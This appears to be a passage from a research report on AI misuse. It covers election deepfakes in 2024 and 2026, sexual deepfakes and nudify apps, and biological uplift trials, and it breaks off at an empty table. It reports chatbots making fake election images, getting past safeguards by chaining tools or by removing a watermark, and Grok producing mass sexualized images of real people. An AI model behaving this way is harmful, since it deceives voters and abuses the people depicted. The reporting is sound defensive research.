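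### Counting the fakes of 2024

The technology magazine WIRED kept a public list of cases in which people used AI to make political content for the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 and judged that in 39 the people responsible had not meant to deceive anyone. Some of these were parodies or chatbot mistakes, and many were campaign materials, such as candidates' speeches translated into languages they did not speak. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used an AI clone of it to talk to voters, and told them he was doing so.

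Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception. For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice impersonator, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. One video on WIRED's list used a hired actor and no AI.

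People who wanted to deceive voters mostly used older methods, which researchers call "cheap fakes." Someone cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in the election misinformation it documented. One Indian fact-checking organization reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

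In December 2024, Meta published figures for its platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. During that year's major elections, AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated. But fact-checkers choose what to rate and can't always tell whether someone used AI. The figure also counts items rather than views, so a fake seen by ten million people counts the same as one seen by ten.

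The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for AI research, counted 16 widely shared fakes during the 2024 British general election and 11 during the European and French elections combined. In an earlier study, it had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections, though some of the 112 had yet to take place. It saw no clear sign that AI had made any result differ from what polls had predicted. That is a crude test, since polls are often wrong by several points.

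Critics object that all these counts include only fakes that somebody noticed. The most convincing fakes may be missing because nobody recognized them, and outsiders can't easily see what members of a private WhatsApp group share. On the other hand, reporters in 2024 were looking for deepfakes in particular, so they may have missed a larger share of the cheap fakes. The counts could therefore either understate or overstate how common deepfakes were relative to cheap fakes.

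Researchers could estimate how many cases the lists missed by comparing two of them, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Another list, by the German Marshall Fund, has 133 cases, starting in September 2023. Suppose this list and WIRED's covered the same period and shared 50 cases. The German Marshall Fund would then have found 50 of WIRED's 78 cases, or 64%. If its 133 cases were also 64% of all cases, the total would be about 207. This estimate would be too low, because famous cases are likely to be on both lists, but it would be better than treating either list as complete.

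### Fakes that might have mattered

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Biden won the primary easily. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, fined the political consultant who had arranged the calls $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

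Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording. They also doubt that many voters would believe the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. That may be too dismissive, because American politicians often send recorded messages, and voters could have taken this for one. But nobody has shown that the call stopped a significant number of people from voting.

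The call had a clearer effect on officials. Within three weeks, the FCC ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls also applied to AI-generated voices. Repeated coverage of one striking case helped make election deepfakes a priority, much as in an availability cascade. The ruling was still reasonable, since it closed a possible loophole with little downside.

Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 is the most cited case of a deepfake that may have changed a result. Two days before the vote, a recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the election. Both said it was fake. Slovak law restricts campaigning just before a vote, which made the recording harder to answer. Šimečka's party came second with about 18%, five points behind the party of Robert Fico,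 who became prime minister.

The recording would have had to move about one voter in 40 directly from Šimečka's party to Fico's to account for the whole gap. That is a lot for one recording in two days, though it might have contributed to the result. Nobody measured how many people heard it, believed it and changed their vote. The researchers Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik later argued that the excitement about the recording had obscured other causes, including Slovaks' low trust in institutions and politicians who spread false stories themselves.

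Online manipulation disrupted Romania's presidential election more than any other election in 2024, but deepfakes were not the main problem. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, won the first round in November. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote after intelligence agencies described coordinated accounts and undisclosed payments to influencers who promoted him on TikTok. An official watching only for fake videos of candidates would have missed this campaign. How much it contributed to his success is still disputed.

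### Why there were so few

Political persuasion is difficult with or without AI. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 experiments in which they showed 49 political ads to about 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved people's opinion of a candidate by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A fake that seemed to reveal a crime might do more, since real scandals have ended campaigns. But the difficulty of persuasion can't explain why people made so few deepfakes, because campaigns spend billions of dollars on ads despite their small effects.

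Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on the demand for misinformation. They argue that people look for content that fits their beliefs, and that those who want false stories can already find plenty, so additional fakes compete for the attention of the same small group of committed partisans. They say this argument applies best to polarized countries with close races, where both sides are equally able to reach voters. A local election with no newspaper coverage could be different, because a fake might be the only thing voters hear about a candidate.

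The demand argument also assumes that propagandists want people to believe a particular falsehood. Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described to CJR another aim, a "majority illusion" in which an opinion seems more common than it is. Fake accounts can create this illusion without deepfakes, just by echoing other people's posts, and AI makes such accounts easy to run.

Older methods were cheap enough that a campaign that wanted one fake did not need AI. AI is a greater concern when someone wants many. If each fake costs $300 without AI, a thousand different ones cost $300,000, and an operation in ten languages also has to pay translators. With AI, each additional version costs almost nothing.

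In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) looked instead at the downsides of deception for the people who attempt it. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, which both have a lot of online propaganda and held national elections in 2024. In Taiwan, they spoke to people who try to counter propaganda, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India, they also spoke to people who make online content, including political consultants, influencers and advertisers.

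The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, not deceive them. They often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter a candidate rather than attack one, because this reduced the risk of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Kapoor and Narayanan give a similar example from Indonesia, where Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, softened his image with a likable cartoon version of himself and won the presidency.

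This explanation fits people who have a local reputation to protect or could end up in an Indian court, but not a foreign intelligence service. Consultants also have good reason to hide covert deepfakes from researchers, so the interviews may make creators look more cautious than they are.

Refusals by a few chatbots can't have been the main obstacle to election deepfakes in 2024. Meta estimated that its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the leading American politicians in the month before the election, and OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000. The companies could claim that their precautions worked, which would make the quiet year an example of the prevention paradox described earlier. But many of those requests were probably jokes, and anyone who was serious could download an open model or use Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which made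 pictures of the candidates with few restrictions. The removal of fake accounts and the threat of fines may have mattered more, but nobody has measured their effect on the number of fakes.

### Two hundred AI ads

The US midterm elections of November 2026 came after two more years of technical progress. The best count of AI use in those elections comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the October figures. The project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) report the earlier ones.

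| Count published in 2026 | AI ads identified | Spending on them | Share that disclosed AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 48% |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| October | 220 | $137 million | 27% |

The project had identified less than $50,000 of spending on such ads for the whole 2024 election cycle. The 2026 total kept growing after the October count. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a post-election figure and reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. In Wesleyan's October count, the Republican share was 81% and the Democratic share was 12%.

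These sums are large, but Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put all political ad spending for the cycle at more than $7 billion by late October. Even $187 million is less than 3% of that. The sums also don't measure how much campaigns spent on AI or on deception. They are mostly what sponsors paid to show the ads, and they include the full amount for an ad even if AI supplied only a few seconds of it.

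The researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers that mentioned AI, and having staff flag suspicious images. They say the result is certainly an undercount. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said they catch obvious deepfakes, such as a scene of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back, but miss subtler uses. The ads they miss could include both harmless retouching and the most convincing fakes.

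Disclosure seems to have become rarer as AI ads became more common. Judging by the percentages, only about nine of the 56 ads added between September and October had a disclaimer, though the researchers may instead have become better at spotting ads without one. Their method favors ads with disclaimers, because those can be found by searching, so the true share of AI ads that disclosed their use of AI was probably lower than 27%.

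### Open and hidden uses

Daepp and colleagues sort AI depictions of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and by whether they promote or attack someone. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, observes that many midterm ads relied on humor and exaggeration, which makes the use of AI obvious. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) and Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, report that other ads contained invented scenes that a viewer could take for real. The table gives an example of each kind.

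| | Obviously artificial | Easy to take for real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotes the sponsor | Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman | A bigger crowd in an ad for Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat |
| Attacks an opponent | A Tooth Fairy who can no longer afford to pay children in Governor Kathy Hochul's New York | Hochul walking with New York City's mayor and reminding him not to say "affordable" |

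The Hochul conversation never happened, and the ad had no disclaimer. A series of ads showing Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia getting beauty treatments also had no disclaimer, according to Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*. Georgia's law didn't require one. Four states prohibited some uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more required some form of disclosure, but no federal law dealt specifically with AI in political ads.

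An ad can mislead viewers even if it discloses that it was made with AI. In Michigan, a political group ran an ad that showed Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game whose cards included "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11." The ad stated, in writing and aloud, that it was made with AI. A viewer who understood that the game was fictional could still conclude that El-Sayed held such views. The group defended the ad, saying it was based on his public statements and on records about him and his associates.

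Attack ads misled people long before AI, using ominous music and quotations taken out of context. With AI, they can also show what looks like real footage of a candidate. CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff* describes an ad in which Ossoff appears to mock farmers. If an actor had read the same lines, viewers would have known it was not Ossoff.

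The people behind most of these ads were easy to identify because campaigns and political groups bought airtime, usually under their own names, and some defended the ads in public. The forecasts for 2024 had mostly concerned people who hide their identities. Such people were also active in 2026, but the clearest example involved text rather than video. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placed almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world.

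The spread of AI ads since 2024 fits the explanation that fear for their reputations restrained campaigns that year. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study which found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told PolitiFact that President Trump's regular use of AI images had made the practice seem normal. That change would be expected to lessen campaigns' fear and lead them to use more AI. But the tools also became better and easier to use in the same two years, which could also explain the rise.

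Campaigns used deepfakes despite voters' disapproval. Greenwood reported a poll in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Campaigns may have expected voters to remember a video's message even if they disliked how it was made.

### Would chatbots make the fakes?

Before the midterms, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, tested AI companies' safeguards. Between February and August 2026, they presented six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with false claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud. They based the questions on social media posts by people who deny election results. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that all six chatbots rejected the claims every time, even when pressed, but made some factual errors.

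The results for images, audio and video were much worse. Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing false content. The fakes included a person stuffing a pile of ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a police raid on a voter registration drive. When the researchers asked chatbots whether these items were authentic, most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated.

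Some safeguards were easy to get around. A tool from the video company Runway made a scene of someone tampering with mail but left out the ballots, and Gemini added them when the researchers uploaded the image. One version of ChatGPT refused to remove a watermark labeling a memo as fictional, but a faster version removed it on request.

The researchers repeated their image requests in October and found that some safeguards had become stronger and others weaker. ChatGPT now responded with obvious cartoons. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta's AI produced a fake executive order on voting by mail that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

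These tests weaken the argument that safeguards prevented a flood of fakes, at least for 2026. They didn't measure how many people asked for such images with bad intentions, or how many voters saw them. AI companies can also intervene after someone has made a fake. Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, reported that the leading companies had set up teams to do this in time for the vote, but no public data show how much the teams stopped.

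Chatbots could also mislead voters without anyone intending it. Kevin Greene of Princeton University checked chatbots' answers to practical questions about voting and found that about 92–95% were accurate, and that they were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports this result and a survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. A wrong answer is serious if it sends a voter to the wrong polling place, but these errors are not misuse, and relatively few voters were exposed to them.

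### What the vote did and didn't reveal

Republicans paid for most of the AI ads and then lost the midterms. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won a Senate seat in Texas after his opponent's campaign ran an ad showing him defacing a Bible with crayon. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

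Talarico won despite such ads, but they may still have affected the vote. A party that loses because of the economy or an unpopular president might have lost by more without its ads. Campaigns also attack hardest in close races, so comparing candidates who faced many AI ads with those who faced few would reveal little about the ads' effect.

*Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study which found that consumers tended to prefer human-made ads to AI-generated ones. But people can dislike an attack ad and still come to distrust the politician it targets.

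To measure the effect properly, researchers could show one randomly chosen group an AI-generated attack, show another group the same accusation in an ordinary ad, and ask both how they planned to vote. But if the AI version changed the votes of one person in 100, and the electorate was evenly divided, they would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Asking participants about their preferences beforehand would reduce this number considerably.

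Effects too small for most studies to detect can still decide an election. If a fake reached a tenth of voters and made 1% of them switch sides, it would change 0.1% of all votes and move the margin by 0.2 percentage points. An ordinary poll could not detect that shift, but it is larger than the 0.01-point margin by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000. So the lack of any known case of a deepfake changing a result is good evidence against large effects but very weak evidence against small ones in close races.

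AI might also persuade voters more effectively through conversation than through video. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that conversations with a chatbot instructed to support a candidate changed people's preferences more than video ads typically do. However, the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and a campaign would have to find voters willing to do the same.

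### Harm to candidates and to trust

Some harms from election deepfakes would not show up in election results. Zach Dembo, a Democrat in Kentucky, told Solender that he had expected opponents to lie about his record, but not about his appearance. Candidates also have to spend time denying things they never said, which an expert quoted by PolitiFact worries will keep them from getting their own message out. A politician who wins has still lost that time, and may have had to watch a stranger's deepfake of her speaking.

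The existence of deepfakes also helps people deny what is true. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend," and Kapoor and Narayanan list it among the real dangers of AI even though they think people exaggerate the threat of political misinformation. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport was AI-generated. He needed only an audience that had heard a great deal about deepfakes, so exaggerated warnings may cause some of the distrust they are meant to prevent.

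Election officials see public trust as their most valuable asset, according to Bode and Groome, and worry that AI content will erode it. Nate Persily of Stanford said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans were losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI made this worse. He may be right about AI, though that trust was already falling before anyone could generate a video with it. To separate AI's effect from that of other causes, researchers would have to follow the same people over several years and record how much AI content they saw.

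### Which predictions failed

The predicted flood of deepfakes did not occur in 2024. Even if the public lists missed nine out of ten, there were only a few thousand in a year when billions of people could vote. A large increase came two years later, but in the form of ads that known sponsors paid to show on television and online. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) came closer a year in advance, suggesting that Republicans were better placed to exploit the technology. They did use it far more in ads, but the election result gives no sign that it brought them the advantage the article described as possible.

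A prediction that election deepfakes will eventually flood in can't be proven wrong if it has no date, so people who made one can fairly say that they were only early. But such a prediction is of little use to officials who have to decide what to prepare for this year.

The prediction that deepfakes would deceive people is harder to judge. Some people clearly tried to deceive others with them in 2024 and again in 2026, but counting realistic fakes measures only attempts, and hardly anyone has measured how often they succeed. For an ad such as the one with Hochul and the mayor, a survey company could test this in a few days by showing voters the ad and asking whether they believe the conversation took place.

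Nobody has confirmed the prediction that deepfakes would change election results. Slovakia remains the strongest candidate, but the evidence there is mainly that the recording coincided with the election, and it probably could not have produced the margin alone. Large effects on national elections now look unlikely with the methods used so far. However, Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* warns that the most effective uses of AI in the midterms may not come to light until 2027 or later. It notes that in 2016 the Trump campaign appeared to be neglecting data and digital advertising, and the public learned only afterwards how heavily the campaign had relied on them.

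Daepp and colleagues found that the word "deepfake" had an outsized influence on which misuses fact-checkers and officials expected, and so on which defenses they prioritized. Many had expected fake videos that would ruin a candidate. In Taiwan, they more often described efforts to make certain political stories seem more widespread than they were. Tools that detect fake faces do not help against these efforts, in which propagandists used AI to translate messages, adapt them to small groups, and reword the same post so that neither moderators nor software would recognize the copies.

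## Sexual deepfakes: a common misuse and its late recognition

Much of the public debate about deepfakes has been about politics, but the first ones were sexual. In November 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" started a forum where people put the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum in February 2018, but the software was already public and programmers kept improving it.

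### Counting deepfakes in 2019

Ajder, Patrini and colleagues at Deeptrace, a Dutch company that developed tools for detecting deepfakes, published one of the first counts of deepfake videos in *The State of Deepfakes* (2019). They found 14,678 videos online in June and July 2019, 84% more than in December 2018, and 96% of them were sexual. Nine websites devoted to sexual deepfakes held 13,254 videos, and mainstream pornography sites held another 802. The sexual share had been the same in the earlier count, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

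The method was more likely to find sexual videos than other deepfakes. Ajder and colleagues searched Google for deepfake pornography sites and counted the videos they found there, but on YouTube they counted only channels that mainly published deepfakes. They would have missed a fake political video that an ordinary user uploaded without calling it a deepfake. Still, the sexual share would fall to half only if they had missed more than 13,000 nonsexual videos, over 20 times as many as they found.

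The count is weaker evidence of who the victims were. On the largest sites, every sexual video that Ajder and colleagues analyzed showed a woman, and 99% of the women were entertainers. But the researchers took names from the videos' titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database of notable people and things. A private person would seldom have an entry, so the method could have missed almost all women who weren't public figures.

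### What people worried about

According to Tech Times (2019), Henry Ajder said that "the debate is all about the politics or fraud" and that many people were forgetting a current harm to women. In VICE, the journalist Joseph Cox also contrasted what political actors might do with deepfakes in the future with what people were already doing with them.

Even Deeptrace's report had three pages on sexual deepfakes and six on politics and cybersecurity. Its two main political cases were videos from Gabon and Malaysia that people suspected were deepfakes. Experts found no sign of manipulation in either, though soldiers who attempted a coup in Gabon had cited the odd look of the president's video.

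The first US federal law on deepfakes, signed in 2019, also focused on elections. It addressed the possible use of deepfakes by foreign powers to influence elections and set up a competition for detection research, according to Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*.

Legislators had some reason to start with election deepfakes, since a single fake released just before a vote could in theory affect a whole country. The Deeptrace count also didn't prove that sexual deepfakes were a common misuse or had many victims. Most of the deepfakes it found were sexual, but there were fewer than 15,000 videos, mostly of celebrities as far as anyone could tell.

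### A market in fake nudes

Nudify apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, made it much easier to target private individuals. In 2019, one service that made custom deepfake videos asked for 250 photographs of the victim. A nudify app can work from a single picture, such as one from a classmate's social media page.

Ajder and colleagues followed an early app of this kind, which worked only on pictures of women. It was free to try, and customers paid $50 to remove a large watermark. The app launched in June 2019. Four days later, the online magazine Motherboard published a critical article, and so many people visited the app's website that it went offline within a day. The creators withdrew the app, saying the world was not ready for it, but sold the business in July for $30,000. Other people were already distributing copies, and two new services were selling what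 they called an improved version.

The article exposed a harmful product but also advertised it. Journalists who cover this misuse can reduce that effect by leaving out the names of services.

The market has grown since. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. This traffic shows that the business had become large before most governments had a law against it. It doesn't measure the number of victims, because one customer may return many times and some visitors never make an image.

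Some customers are teenagers. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, in which 24 respondents admitted to making a deepfake nude of someone else. About 17 of the 24 had learned of the tools through social media, and about 12 through a search engine. The group is too small for exact percentages, but the answers suggest that social media and search companies could make these services harder to find.

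### How many people it happens to

Surveys give very different figures because they ask about different things. Umbach and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey adults in ten countries, using quotas for age, gender and region. Thorn surveyed young people online, with consent from a parent or caregiver for those under 18. A year later, Thorn repeated its question using panels of volunteers and reported the results in *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026).

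The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) asked about whole schools. *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024) provides its 2024 figures. CDT surveyed teachers again for *Hand in Hand*, and a CDT newsletter gives the new figure.

| Who answered, and when | Number | What they reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults in ten countries, May–June 2023 | 16,693 | As an adult, being the target of a sexual deepfake video, or of a threat to share one | 2.2% |
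| Americans aged 13–20, September–October 2024 | 1,200 | Someone had made a deepfake nude of them | 6% |
| Americans aged 13–17, November–December 2025 | 657 | The same | 4% |
| US high-school students, June–August 2024 | 1,316 | Hearing of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school in the past school year | 15% |
| US teachers of grades 6–12, June–August 2024 | 1,006 | The same | 11% |
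| US teachers of grades 6–12, June–August 2025 | 806 | Sexual deepfakes shared within their school in the past school year | 21% |

The 2.2% figure for adults leaves out a large part of the problem because it counts only deepfake videos. Umbach and colleagues first asked about digitally altered images, then whether any was a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake. Someone whose colleague had made a single fake photograph of her would not be counted. Some of the 2.2% may also have answered yes by mistake. If one in 100 people who had never been targeted did so, they would account for nearly half of the figure.

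Thorn asked teenagers whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of them. The question covered both photographs and videos, but the answers leave out images the teenagers didn't know about. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, 6% said yes in 2024 and 4% in 2025. With samples this small, the drop could easily be due to chance.

If the 4% figure is right, more than 800,000 American teenagers have been targeted. The AI Incident Database added only 12 incidents involving sexual images in three months of 2026.

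The 15% and 11% in CDT's survey are the shares of people who had heard of a deepfake, not the shares who were victims. If one fake circulates in a school of 1,000, every student there could report having heard of it. The rise among teachers from 11% to 21% is large, but may partly reflect a change in what CDT asked. The 2024 question was about deepfakes that depicted someone connected with the school, while the newsletter refers to deepfakes shared within the school.

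The surveys also differ on whether boys or girls are affected more often. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 5% of teenage boys and 2% of girls said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. But among students who had heard of cases at school, 51% told CDT that more of the cases involved girls, and 14% said more involved boys. Boys may make such images of one another as jokes or bullying, or girls may be less likely to find out about images of themselves, but neither survey has the data to test these explanations.

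### Schools, Taylor Swift and Grok

In October 2023, students at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, made fake nudes of classmates. Two of the girls targeted, Francesca Mani and Elliston Berry, both 14, began campaigning for new laws.

In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. One post reached more than 45 million views before X removed it, and the company temporarily blocked searches for her name. Within a week, US senators introduced a bill that would let victims of such images sue. The Senate passed it that July, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before the session ended.

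Another bill, the Take It Down Act, did become law. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, and Cruz cited Berry's experience as a main reason for it. Congress passed it with very little opposition, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

School cases continued that autumn, when AI-generated nude images spread through a middle school in Louisiana. The authorities charged two boys, but by then the school had expelled one of the victims for starting a fight, according to PBS's *AP report* (2026).

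From late December 2025, many X users asked Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the network, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group included images of people in swimwear and did not establish who had consented. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and in mid-January X said it had stopped the chatbot from editing pictures of real people in this way.

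Nudify websites had offered something similar for years, but their customers used them in private. On X, anyone could see the requests and results under a woman's own photograph. This made the harm worse for her and much harder for politicians to overlook.

### Laws and investigations

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images, and copies of them, within 48 hours of a victim's request (Hays Post, *FTC*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal rule, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, according to Newsroom America. By September it was taking complaints about platforms that missed the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

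The act deals with publication, so it does little about an image that a classmate makes but doesn't publish. The removal rule also helps only victims who know that an image exists and where it is. Civil-liberties groups, including CDT, warned that platforms might remove lawful pictures rather than risk missing the deadline.

Minnesota went further and prohibited nudification technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, thinks people should shun nudify apps and avoid using Grok for the same purpose, but argues that the ban is so broad that it is probably unconstitutional.

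In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including altered ones. A law passed in June 2025 also made it a crime to create them or ask someone else to, but that offense was not yet in force when the Grok scandal began. The government brought it into force within weeks. It had also announced plans in December 2025 to ban nudification tools.

An EU directive adopted in May 2024 requires member states to criminalize the sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027. After the Grok scandal, the European Parliament also backed an amendment to the AI Act that would ban AI systems for making such images.

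In January 2026, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations into X and xAI. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to the network.

### Did it take a scandal?

This history seems to support the view that a common misuse gets attention only once it becomes vivid. Deeptrace published its count in 2019, but the federal law came in 2025, after the school cases and the Swift images. The timing in Britain suggests this even more strongly, because the offense of creating such images was already in statute, and the main change in January 2026 was that the public could see the images Grok was producing.

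But many people acted before these scandals. Reddit closed its forum about three months after it opened. California passed laws against both political and sexual deepfakes in 2019, and Umbach and colleagues list Virginia, New York and Georgia as other states with early laws against sexual deepfakes. In 2022, a member of Congress introduced a federal bill, and the European Commission proposed what became the 2024 directive.

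Researchers had also begun paying more attention before the Swift images appeared. Umbach and colleagues found 284 results on Google Scholar for "deepfake pornography" from 2017 to 2019, and 1,480 from 2022 and 2023. That is about eight times as many per year, although research on deepfakes of all kinds also grew in that period.

People noticed the problem without a famous victim. It seems that campaigners and legislators had already prepared the remedies, and that vivid cases helped determine when governments adopted them. The harm was probably growing too. The creators of the early nudify app reported about 545,000 visits to its website in June 2019, the month it launched, according to Ajder and colleagues. The 16 websites in the San Francisco case averaged more than 30 million visits a month in early 2024. Governments may have acted when they did partly because more people were being hurt.

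The Grok scandal can't have caused the Take It Down Act, which was already law, and the Swift images can't have caused the state laws of 2019, which came earlier. But this history alone can't show what Congress would have done if the Swift images had never spread. A better test would be whether US states with a widely reported school case passed laws sooner than similar states without one.

In CDT's survey, 80% of teachers who had heard of a sexual deepfake involving their school said the school had done something about the problem that year, compared with 38% of other teachers. This suggests that schools often act only after an incident. But some of the gap may exist because teachers at schools with clear policies are more likely to hear about cases.

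If vivid cases did speed up these laws, the attention they drew helped people with a common problem. It also helped people with an older and more common one, because the Take It Down Act covers real intimate images shared without consent as well as deepfakes. In the same survey, 31% of students had heard of someone at their school sharing real images this way, about twice the share who had heard of sexual deepfakes.

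### Who bears the harm when nobody counts

When no one measures a harm, victims have to prove that it exists, and many don't come forward. In a Thorn survey, 62% of young people who had not been targeted said they would tell a parent or another trusted relative if they were, and 53% said they would report it to the police. Among the 82 who had been targeted, only 34% had told a relative and 21% had gone to the police. A police department that relied on complaints could miss about four cases in five.

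Schools also gave victims little help. In the 2024 survey, only 5% of teachers said their school had provided resources for getting such images removed from the internet, while 23% said it had updated its rules on punishment. Education Week (2026) describes schools that now warn students about the criminal law to deter them. These warnings may prevent some cases, but a girl whose picture is already circulating needs someone at school who can help her get it taken down.

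## Biological and cyber misuse: feared threats put to the test

Sexual deepfakes had victims years before most governments acted. By contrast, companies and governments started testing for the dangers of AI-assisted biological weapons and AI-run hacking before anyone had recorded a serious case. Since then, researchers have run trials to see whether AI helps people with dangerous biology, and hackers have used AI to break into companies and governments.

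### Trials of written plans

Most of the biological trials measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with AI than with other available tools. Typically, one group gets an AI model and the internet, another gets only the internet, and both write a plan. Experts then grade the plans, but nobody carries them out.

The first sizable trials found little uplift. In January 2024, OpenAI reported on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some of whom could use its GPT-4 model. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same month, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a trial in which 36 people of varied expertise played attackers. It also found no significant difference. RAND's participants used public models, which sometimes refused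 to answer, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards.

In Anthropic's own trials, which used Claude with its safeguards removed, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The groups had only 8 to 10 people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). It credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with running such a trial, but it left out an earlier one by OpenAI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

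In April 2026, Anthropic reported a harder test. Biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons background wrote laboratory plans for a difficult, already published procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible mistakes, any of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using the new Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes, while ten using the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but even its best plan had two of the 18 mistakes.

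Groups this small can give odd results. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than those who later used its successor. The difference may be due to chance, or to the fact that the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours of work over four days instead of three.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a test of whether the AI developer's Beam model helped novices more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. This comparison comes closer to measuring the marginal risk of releasing Beam, but it can't show how much both models help.

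| Model and date of report | People using it | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
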